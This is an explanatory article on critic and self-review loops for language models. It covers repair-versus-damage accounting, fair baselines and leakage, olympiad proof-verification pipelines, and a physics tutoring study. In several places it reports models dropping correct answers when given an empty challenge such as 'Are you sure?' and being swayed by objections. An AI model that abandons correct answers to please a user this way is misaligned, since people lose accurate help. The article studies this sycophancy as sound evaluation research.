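# When a critic model improves another language model's answers

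## How a critic loop works and how to tell whether it helped

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes its answer from beginning to end, and the user normally sees that first version. A critic loop adds two steps. A critic reads the answer and comments on it, and then a model rewrites the answer using those comments. The model that wrote the first answer is called the actor. The actor usually does the rewriting too, but if a different model does it, that model is called the reviser.

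*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5. A host has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. The model first subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, so it discounted for absence twice and arrived at nine bags and $18. The researchers then told it to review its answer and find problems. It replied that the calculation should start from the number of people invited, which gives 16 × 3/4 = 12 bags, and corrected its answer to $24. The same instruction sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is the main reason these loops are hard to judge.

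*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) gave the loop its standard form. It used one model with separate prompts to write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, and repeated the last two steps for up to four rounds or until the comments indicated that nothing was left to fix. The prompts asked for comments that identified a specific phrase and proposed a specific change. For example, when a program added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the model commented that this was slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which the rewrite used. Over seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, revised outputs scored about 20 points higher on average than the same models' single attempts, though several of those scores were preference votes on dialogue or style. On school mathematics the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT commented that everything looked good for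 94% of the answers. Early tests by other groups on reasoning tasks were mostly negative.

Developers also care about the loop because it can help with training and oversight. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that feed critiques and revised answers back into training, so that a comment, good or bad, can change the model permanently. For that reason, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic only when it identifies a real weakness, the actor acts on the comment, and the answer improves in that respect. In oversight, a person who cannot check a long proof or program unaided may be able to do so with a critic's comments, provided that the comments are mostly true.

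### Variants

In self-critique, one model is both actor and critic. This needs no second system, but a gap in the model's knowledge affects its comments as much as its answer. A separate critic may be stronger than the actor, weaker, or a close relative from the same developer. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation furthest, using models of different sizes as actor, critic and reviser. The critic can also be something other than a language model, such as a test suite that runs the actor's code or a database used to check its facts.

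Any of these can run for several rounds, and designs differ in how much of the earlier rounds they include in the actor's prompt. Madaan and colleagues included every earlier draft and comment, while other experiments included only the latest answer.

In debate, several models each act as both actor and critic. Each model answers the question, reads the others' answers and arguments, and revises its own answer. The final answer comes from a count of the participants' answers or from a judge, a model or person that chooses between answers without writing one.

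### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose that an actor gets a fraction p of the questions right at its first attempt. Revision turns some wrong answers right; their share of all the wrong answers is the repair rate, r. It also turns some right answers wrong, and their share of all the right answers is the damage rate, h. Accuracy after revision is then

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

where p(1 − h) is the right answers that survive and (1 − p)r the wrong ones that the loop repairs. This is bookkeeping. As Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out, it holds exactly for any set of questions that an experimenter scores before and after revision by the same right-or-wrong rule.

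The loop helps only if its repairs outnumber its breakages, that is, if (1 − p)r is larger than ph. Rearranged, the condition is

r/h > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers, which the loop could damage, to wrong answers, which it could repair. This ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers overall accuracy even if the loop repairs every error.

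In an invented example, a critic with a repair rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.05 comments on 1,000 answers from each of two actors.

| First-answer accuracy (invented) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 75.5% |
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 88.5% |

Although the rates are the same in both rows, one actor gains 5.5 points and the other loses 1.5. The break-even accuracy is r/(r + h), which is about 85.7% here.

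Real models show the same pattern. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for eleven models by asking each question a second time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the small Llama3-8B-Instruct repaired 44.9% of its errors and damaged 8.3% of its right answers, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its errors and damaged only 3.2% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it started with almost fifteen right answers for every wrong one. Comparing net gains across actors of different strength can therefore be badly misleading about which critic is better.

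Published results often give only the accuracy before and after the loop, which isn't enough to calculate the repair and damage rates. In one case Reitich works through, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after self-critique. The loop may have damaged eight right answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all nine wrong ones. Even with complete records, nine wrong answers are too few to estimate the repair rate precisely.

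### Inside the two rates

Repair requires the critic to detect the error and the actor to carry out the correction properly, so r is roughly the detection rate times the uptake. Damage requires the critic to flag a right answer as wrong (a false alarm) and the actor to abandon that answer, so h is roughly the false-alarm rate times how often the actor abandons a right answer after a false alarm.

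In the invented case, the repair rate of 0.30 might come from a critic that detects 60% of errors and an actor that fixes half of those. The damage rate of 0.05 might come from false alarms on 25% of right answers, a fifth of which the actor then changes to wrong ones. With a strong actor, reducing false alarms can help more than detecting more errors. For the actor at 90%, a critic that detected 90% of errors would raise the repair rate to 0.45, and the loop would only break even. Halving the false alarms without changing detection would turn the loss of 1.5 points into a gain of 0.75.

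Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of split against data in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. Their critic is a program that looks up a model's chemical claims in reference databases and returns the correct value, which makes each rate fairly easy to measure. Of the molecular formulas the models committed to, 22% were wrong at first. The program caught 82% of these errors, and the models repaired 97% of the ones it caught. Ignoring damage, these rates predict a remaining error of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%; they observed 4%.

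A high detection rate doesn't always lead to better answers. For formation energies, which are harder to check, the researchers added a detector that flagged any case where a model's repeated answers disagreed. The share of errors detected rose from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector could not supply the correct value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right when the model tried again. It also flagged 94% of the correct answers from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. A critic that flags every answer detects every error, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

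Actors don't fully use feedback even when it is good. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution, and let the actor try up to ten times. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the best models still ended 15 to 25% below the level they would have reached had they acted on all the feedback. The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors to the actor's failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

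Multiplying detection by uptake assumes that undetected errors stay uncorrected, which is often false. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, while GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% and corrected 26.8%. If both Claude figures refer to the same errors, the model corrected at least a fifth of the errors it hadn't detected, simply by trying again. The product is a useful guide to where a loop fails, but it is not an identity like the accuracy formula.

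A model's readiness to give in is easiest to see when the criticism is empty. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) followed every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Every right answer therefore met a false alarm, so the damage rate in this experiment measures readiness to give in. That rate depended on the model and the questions, and the balance between repairs and damage depended heavily on how long a reply the model could write. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), the small model Qwen3-4B repaired 12.3% of its errors on a general-knowledge test and gave up 8.4% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change within the noise. With 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43.2% and gave up 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports instead that empty challenges broke right answers and did not repair wrong ones.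 How much room the models had to reason may explain part of the disagreement, but Lee tested only four small models on multiple-choice questions.

The wording of an objection also matters. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models, with each replay matched to a run that left out the user's objection. The models most easily swayed by a flat assertion of the opposite answer were generally not the ones most easily swayed by a challenge that asserted nothing. A single score for how easily a model gives in would therefore be hard to apply from one critic to another.

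An experimenter also can't freely choose a high repair rate and a low damage rate by rewriting the prompt. Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama3-8B-Instruct, averaging over three tests. A prompt that urged the model to find faults raised the repair rate from 29.3% to 48.7%, but it also raised the damage rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt that urged confidence cut the damage rate to 3.8% but halved the repair rate. The fault-finding prompt lowered the ratio r/h from about 3.2 to 1.5, so the harsher self-review was useful only to an actor that was wrong about 40% of the time or more.

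### What happens over several rounds

If r and h stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards r/(r + h) wherever it started. The two invented actors, which start at 70% and 90%, would both move towards 85.7%. The same group, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that the predicted curves closely matched the results of five rounds of re-asking on eight models. They showed each model only its latest answer, which helps keep r and h constant. A loop that keeps its whole history may behave differently.

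When h is zero, the formula predicts that accuracy climbs to 100% for any repair rate above zero. Yang and colleagues (2025) found this when they protected right answers from revision. Jiang and colleagues also protected right answers, but their scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off below 100%. The repair rate probably falls as the loop goes on, because the actor fixes the easy errors first and has a repair rate near zero on some questions.

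### Controls for a fair test

A rise in accuracy after criticism does not establish that the criticism caused it, because the actor also had a second attempt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how well models revise deliberately flawed answers with and without feedback. A large model succeeded 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model succeeded 77.9% and 42.7% of the time. Most of the large model's success did not depend on feedback, but without this comparison all of it would have been attributed to the feedback.

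There are several ways to run the second attempt as a baseline, and each tests something different. The actor can start afresh without seeing its old answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared self-revision with fresh attempts on multiple-choice maths and found no significant improvement from self-revision in any of five models. The actor can also revise its old answer without any comments, as in the critic-free runs of Yang, Harris and colleagues. Or it can be told only that its answer is wrong. One test condition in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the critique with "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." For a critic that comments only when it has found an error, this is the hardest of these baselines to beat, because it also tells the actor that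 the answer is wrong. Lee's results suggest also allowing replies of the same length in every condition.

A second attempt can raise the score without changing any answer, because grading programs usually extract the final answer from the model's text and mark the response wrong if they cannot find one. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) distinguished answers that changed from answers that only became readable to the grading program. In a small check on two very large models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points across five settings, but changed answers contributed nothing to the gain in any of them.

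The first prompt needs as much care as the later ones. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The opening prompt did not make clear that all of them were required, but the feedback step did. The loop raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the opening prompt and got 81.8% from a single attempt, though with a newer version of the model. Adding the loop then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of criticism in the original test came from giving the model clearer instructions in the feedback step.

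A critic loop also uses more computing than a single answer. One round of separate comment and revision takes three model calls, and three rounds take seven. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) argues that those seven calls should be compared with a majority vote among seven independent answers, the simplest known way to turn extra computing into extra accuracy. A debate among three models that answer once and then revise twice produces nine answers, so it should be compared with a vote among nine. Counting tokens is stricter than counting calls, because a call that includes a long critique uses more tokens than one that includes only the question. Voting does better in many of these comparisons, though *CoRefine* (2026) reports a refinement method that equals or beats a twenty-answer vote on most of its tests with fewer tokens. Majority voting requires answers that a program can count. For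 an essay or a plan, the equivalent is to generate several drafts and have a judge pick one.

Some experiments stop the loop as soon as the answer is right. This requires knowing the right answer, and it sets the damage rate to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues found that such a rule accounted for the gains in several early papers on self-correction. The rule is appropriate for measuring uptake, which is why Jiang and colleagues revise only wrong answers, and they state that accuracy in their loop cannot fall. However, these experiments do not estimate how the loop would change accuracy for a user who does not know which answers are wrong.

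A reader also needs to know whether the critic saw the correct solution. Experiments with a reference-conditioned critic, which sees the solution, test how well an actor takes advice, but they are a poor guide to how well a critic would find the errors unaided. Such a critic may also leak the answer. Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer wherever a pattern search found it in the comments, but they left the intermediate steps, so a comment could still lead the actor to the answer. One condition in the critique-distillation experiments goes further by deleting any listed error whose comment contains the reference answer, unless the student's own solution already contained it. Another condition supplies the answer without a critique, to measure the effect of the answer alone.

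Leakage can also happen without a reference solution if the critic is good enough to solve the problem. Reitich had one small model read another's worked solution before answering each of 500 arithmetic problems. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it read solutions by Llama 3.2, but Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% by itself, so asking Llama alone would have done almost as well. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The models read solutions rather than critiques, but a critic that writes "the answer should be 24" gives away an answer in much the same way. When the critic is the stronger model, evaluations should report its own score on the questions alongside the actor's revised score.

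## A model that reviews its own answers

An actor can review its own answers, so a second model is worth adding only if it improves them more than self-review does. In 2023 this was easy to achieve, because self-review usually made answers to reasoning questions worse. It is harder now, at least on problems where a model can check its work.

### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues chose three tests on which earlier groups had reported large gains from self-correction. These were GSM8K, the multiple-choice CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. To save money, GPT-4 answered only 200 from each of the first two sets and 100 from the third. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In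 one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops when the answer is right | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
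| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain depended on the stopping rule. When the rule kept GPT-3.5's right answers from being changed, the model fixed about 35% of its errors on GSM8K, but it could not tell which answers needed fixing. On multiple-choice questions, the rule also helps by revealing that the model's choice was wrong, which leaves it one fewer option to consider. Without the rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong options that look relevant to the question, combined with a review prompt that pushes the model towards a different choice.

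None of the three review prompts tested on two further models, Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, raised accuracy. The wording affected how much accuracy fell. Llama 2 dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K after a prompt that asked it to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% after one that asked it to verify the answer and explain. With the second prompt, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200.

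Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error detection and correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of artificial problem, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. On four of the tasks, people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. When the researchers had models check each step separately, the models found more errors but also reported more errors in solutions that had none.

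To test correction, the researchers discarded the marked step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. On object tracking, this repaired 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when they chose the location at random. On the other four tasks, it repaired between 18% and 37%, compared with 5% to 22% for a random location. Both conditions gave PaLM 2 a second attempt, so knowing the location clearly helped. But most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

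A model's own guess at an error's location is a poor substitute for the marked location. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, adding such a guess to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's repair rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. A wrong guess probably leads the model to rework a correct step. Locating errors more accurately may require a model trained to do it. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model on four of their tasks and tested it on the fifth, and it usually located errors better than the much larger PaLM 2 did. Its accuracy was still at most 38%, well below the 60 to 70% that the method appeared to need in their simulations.

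### Newer models and easier checks

These models are now several generations old. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran similar loops on newer models and found that self-review raised the models' average score on every test. The largest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, in which a model assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find, but a model can easily check one by going through the clauses one at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, because it fixed about 74% of its errors and made none of its right answers wrong.

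The same model did much worse on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. On 200 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and got 22 other questions right that it had first missed. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but the changes look more like new guesses than corrections.

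To test whether ease of checking explains the difference, Stav and colleagues had two strong models rate how easy it is to check answers to 23 task types from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The ratings correlated with the average gain from self-review (0.65, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). The amount of reasoning a task requires also correlated with the gain (0.54). Self-review raised the score on object counting, which is easy to check, by 10.1 points and lowered the score on movie recommendation, which is hard to check and needs little reasoning, by 4.3.

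The baseline in all these tests is a single answer, so the gains include whatever a second attempt would have achieved without a review. The prompts may also have favoured the loop. On part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt asked for a short, exact answer, while the review prompt asked the model to examine the reasoning, so some of the improvement may come simply from the model doing more reasoning.

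Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the study, gained the least, rising from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It corrected only about 9% of its errors, but its accuracy still rose because it changed just 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 2023, GPT-4 had started from a similar score on CommonSenseQA, but its accuracy fell.

### Refining compared with sampling again

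A stricter test compares self-review with a vote among independent answers. In the method of Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem. In each of four rounds it continues or rewrites every solution, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote among the eight final answers decides. The researchers also ran the loop without the critique step, so that the model corrected its work with no comments to go on. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, were:

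| Test | Vote among eight first answers | Refined without critique | Refined with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 3.33% | 0.0% | 6.67% |
| AMC | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |

On MATH500, the full loop beat the vote by 28.6 points, and it still won by 26.2 points when the researchers removed the critique. The critique therefore added 2.4 points, or 12 questions out of 500. It added two questions on AIME25 and two on AMC. With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it added 1.2 points on MATH500 and nothing on AIME24. The critique also uses an extra model call per solution in every round, so even these small gains may partly reflect the extra computing.

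The comparison with voting uses very unequal amounts of compute, since eight refined solutions take 104 model calls and eight plain ones take eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of samples, not the compute. They argue against simply adding votes because new samples mostly repeat old ideas. On AIME24, going from two samples to 32 raised the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. That is a reason to expect little from a larger vote, but a vote among about 100 answers would have tested this directly.

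They also tracked how answers changed between rounds. The majority answer continued to change from wrong to right through the rounds, with limited changes from right to wrong. In individual solutions, however, the correction step turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right for some models and rounds. Majority voting kept many of these new errors from affecting the final answer, a protection that a user running the same loop on one solution would not have.

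One of the paper's examples is a geometry problem about a triangle ABC with AB = BC, where the answer is 28°. Five of the eight solutions ended at 28°. Another was right after the second and third rounds but ended at 112° because the critique missed a new mistake. In a solution that gave 28° throughout, the model criticized the argument and rewrote it. The paper presents this rewrite as the solution's first valid derivation, but it wrongly equates the angles at B and C, when AB = BC makes those at A and C equal. Grading only final answers would not detect this kind of damage, because the answer stayed correct.

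### One model on olympiad proofs

Proof competitions avoid that problem because graders mark the whole argument. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade models' proofs for the 2025 contest. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one for grading. No model reached 40% with this best-of-32 method. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% and Grok 4 scored 21.4%.

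*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that each of these models solved five of the six problems when run in the following loop.

1. The model writes a proof. The prompt tells it to offer partial results if it cannot find a complete solution.
2. It reviews and improves the proof. This step mostly provides more room to reason, since Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step.
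3. With a new prompt, the model acts as a grader and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the proof of it is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to fix anything.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the proof using the list and returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

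The difference from best-of-32 is large but hard to interpret, because Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure an unspecified number of times per problem and their main evidence that the published proofs are correct is the proofs themselves. They also cite firmer evidence from MathArena, whose evaluators ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 university competition that took place after the code's release. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. It did not help any of the three models solve the sixth IMO problem. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie.

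In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a larger loop on 30 olympiad problems with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In their best single-model version, one specially trained copy wrote 128 proofs per problem and judged each up to 64 times. It accepted a proof only if at least 60 judgments were usable and every usable one gave full marks. If it accepted none, it rewrote the 32 best proofs four times each, for up to eight rounds. A jury of three other developers' models scored the accepted proofs at 47 of 210 points after the first round and 152 after the eighth. Adding the best available proof for each problem without an accepted one brought the total to 180.

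The rise from 47 to 152 overstates how much the model repaired, because some good proofs existed in the first round but had not passed the check. A better baseline is the top-ranked proof from a pool of first attempts, which scored 135 points with 128 attempts per problem and 139 with 256. The full loop scored 180, although it could write up to 1,024 proofs per problem. Doubling the number of first attempts added only 4 points, so rewriting probably contributed something that sampling did not.

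These scores come from models and can be too high. At the 2026 IMO, a system that combined three versions of Nemotron earned 30 of 42 points from the official graders, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifier and the outside jury both estimated about 32. Both had credited proofs for problems 3 and 6 that earned only one point each from the official graders.

The strongest models now do so well on this contest that a loop has nothing left to improve. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models' scores on the 2026 problems when run in their developers' own coding agents with their scores when run in AutoFyn, another agent system. Switching to AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both settings.

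### Training, context and repeated checks

Ease of checking cannot fully explain these results, because olympiad proofs are hard to check. The models in the proof loops had also learned to reason at length before answering, and *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives evidence that this training matters. Tsui planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Fourteen open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply. They had the knowledge to correct it but usually continued without doing so.

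Tsui traces this to the examples models learn from. In the ordinary training sets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the gap by 76%, and just adding "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%. A model with reasoning training may therefore correct many mistakes before it gives its first answer, leaving fewer for a separate review to find.

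Based on the same experiment, it may help to show a model its work as if someone else had written it. The prompt for Huang and Yang's olympiad verifier does this by presenting the proof as a solution to grade. Reviewing the work in a fresh session does much the same. But the benefit is smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Planted errors are often easy to recognise, whereas a model's own errors may reflect something it doesn't know.

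The proof loops also use repeated checks differently from the 2023 experiments, where one review could permanently replace a right answer. Moshkov and colleagues tested their verifiers on 300 proofs, most of them difficult cases. When a proof needed full marks from all eight judgments to pass, the specially trained copy accepted 12.4% of the wrong proofs and rejected 64.2% of the right ones. A critic that rejected so many right answers would ruin a loop that overwrites its work. In the proof loops, a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the model can improve it or submit it at the end, so rejecting a right proof mainly adds time. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search.

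Repeated checks help only when they don't all miss the same error. The combined system accepted 25 proofs in this test, and the outside jury gave one of them zero points because a counterexample disproved its answer. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged that proof eight times and given it full marks all 24 times.

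## Small and large models tutored through graduate physics problems

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALAR, a system in which one language model, the actor, attempts a graduate physics problem and a second, the critic, comments on each attempt. The critic is given the correct solution and told not to reveal it, whereas the models that checked olympiad proofs had to find errors unaided, and sometimes every check missed the same error. Because SCALAR's critic has the solution, the results show how well an actor uses informed advice.

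The researchers ran the loop about 2,200 times with three pairings of actor and critic. They also varied the instructions that told the actor how to think and the critic how to phrase its comments, so they could compare the effect of the choice of models with that of the wording of the prompts.

### The loop and its three problems

Each round has three steps.

1. The actor writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it alongside the reference solution and comments on the errors.
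3. A judge, also a language model with the reference solution, scores the actor's work and decides whether it passes.

A run ended when a solution passed, the score stopped changing, or the actor reached its limit of four solutions for the DeepSeek models and five for Claude Haiku. Until then, the actor received the critic's comments, but not the judge's score, and tried again. Because the judge took no part in the conversation, other models could rescore the saved transcripts later. But the judge read the critic's comments along with the solution, so a comment could affect the score even if the solution stayed the same.

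Two of the problems come from Peskin and Schroeder's textbook on quantum field theory, which treats particles as ripples in fields that fill space. The correlation problem (2.3 in the book) asks how strongly a field's values at two points are related when the points are too far apart for light to pass between them in the time available. The answer is

(m/4π²r) K₁(mr)

where m is the particle's mass, r is the distance and K₁ is a standard function, a modified Bessel function, that falls off almost exponentially at large distances. Reaching it takes a long but routine integral.

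In the decay problem (4.2), the solver must work out how long a heavy particle lasts before it breaks up into two identical lighter ones. This takes less algebra but more care about what to count. The interaction can produce the two light particles in two equivalent ways, which multiplies the decay rate by four. Because the particles are identical, a sum over all directions counts each outcome twice, so the solver has to halve the result. Forgetting either factor gives a formula of the right form with the wrong number in front.

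The string problem (2.7 in Polchinski's *String Theory*) concerns the surface that a string sweeps out as it moves. Quantities on this surface have "weights", pairs of numbers that describe how they change when the surface is rescaled. The solver must confirm the given weights of five quantities by working out what happens when two quantities approach the same point, and identify which of the five transform in the simplest way, as tensors. The second half repeats the exercise in a theory with an extra background field, without giving the weights.

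### Personas, feedback strategies and marking

Each actor received one of 12 personas, which combined a level of expertise with a style of reasoning. The prompt described the model as an expert in theoretical physics or as a graduate student who was still learning, or it did not mention expertise. For style, it told the model to check every algebraic step, rely on physical intuition, or question every assumption, or it gave no advice.

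The critic used one of five feedback strategies, which the paper summarises as follows.

| Strategy | Instruction to the critic |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | "Aggressively challenge every claim" and insist on a reason for every step |
| Strict | Point out each error exactly and supply the corrected version |
| Pedagogical | Use "Socratic questioning" to lead the solver to an error without naming it |
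| Lenient | Concentrate on the correct parts, make "gentle suggestions" and be content with partial progress |
| Default | No instruction about style |

These instructions change the content of the comments as well as their tone. A strict critic supplies the corrected expression, while a pedagogical one asks a question instead. To isolate the effect of tone, an experiment would have to reword the same criticism, as some translation experiments do.

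Twelve personas and five strategies make 60 combinations. The researchers ran each combination five times on each of the three problems with the DeepSeek actors, for 900 runs per actor. They covered Haiku less evenly, with 300 runs on the correlation problem, 83 on the decay problem and 51 on the string problem.

The judge marks each solution out of 100. Correctness is worth 50 points, and mathematical rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency are worth ten each. The correctness mark depends on the share of steps that contain errors. A solution with no errors and the right result earns all 50 points, one with errors in fewer than 10% of its steps earns 42 to 49, and one with errors in 10 to 30% earns 27 to 41.

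To pass, a solution needs at least 80 points in total, at least 40 for correctness, and a final answer mathematically equivalent to the reference. A rearranged formula is acceptable, but a wrong sign or a missing factor of two always fails. A flawed derivation that reaches the right formula could still pass, since 40 points for correctness falls in the band for solutions with errors in 10 to 30% of their steps.

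### Results for the three pairings

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its critic. DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had a second copy of itself as its critic. The same 70B critic also worked with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives the share of runs that passed in each pairing, as judged by QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

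| Actor and critic | Correlation problem | Decay problem | String problem | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 96.4% | 27.5% | not comparable |
| DeepSeek 70B with itself | 64.7% | 90.7% | 41.7% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek 8B with the 70B | 69.0% | 54.3% | 34.0% | 52.4% |

The 70B model's average score rose from 67.3 for the first answer to 80.7 for the last. The 8B model gained almost the same amount, 13.3 points, and finished at 76.6. With the same critic, the larger model did not benefit more from the advice on average, and its lead stayed at about four points.

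The difference in pass rates is larger, but almost all of it comes from the decay problem, where the 70B model led by 36 points. On the correlation problem, the 8B model led slightly, by a margin within the noise. The 8B model seems to have handled the long calculation about as well as its critic would have, but to have struggled with the conceptual problem. One problem of each kind is not enough to establish a general pattern.

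In the 70B pairing, as in the self-review experiments, one model plays both roles. But here the copy acting as critic also has the solution, which fills many of the gaps in the model's knowledge.

All these pass rates depend on the judge. On the string problem, QwQ passed 27.5% of Haiku's runs, but Sonnet, Haiku's critic and original judge, passed only 3%. The researchers stopped expanding the Haiku runs on this problem because so few were passing. The problem has two parts and no single final formula, so judges may disagree more about what counts as equivalent. The counting rule also favours QwQ, which judged the runs later. When Sonnet didn't pass a solution, the run usually continued, and QwQ could count it as a success if any of up to five solutions met its standard, even if a later one didn't.

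Niarchos and colleagues preferred QwQ as the judge because its scores broadly agreed with their own reading of selected transcripts and, on a small sample, were closer than the 70B model's to those of stronger closed models. Scores rose during the dialogue under every judge they tried, but the ranking of the two DeepSeek actors changed with the judge. The DeepSeek results on the string problem should also be treated with caution because QwQ judged them, and the gap between 3% and 27.5% suggests that Sonnet might have scored them much lower.

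### How much of the gain came from the criticism

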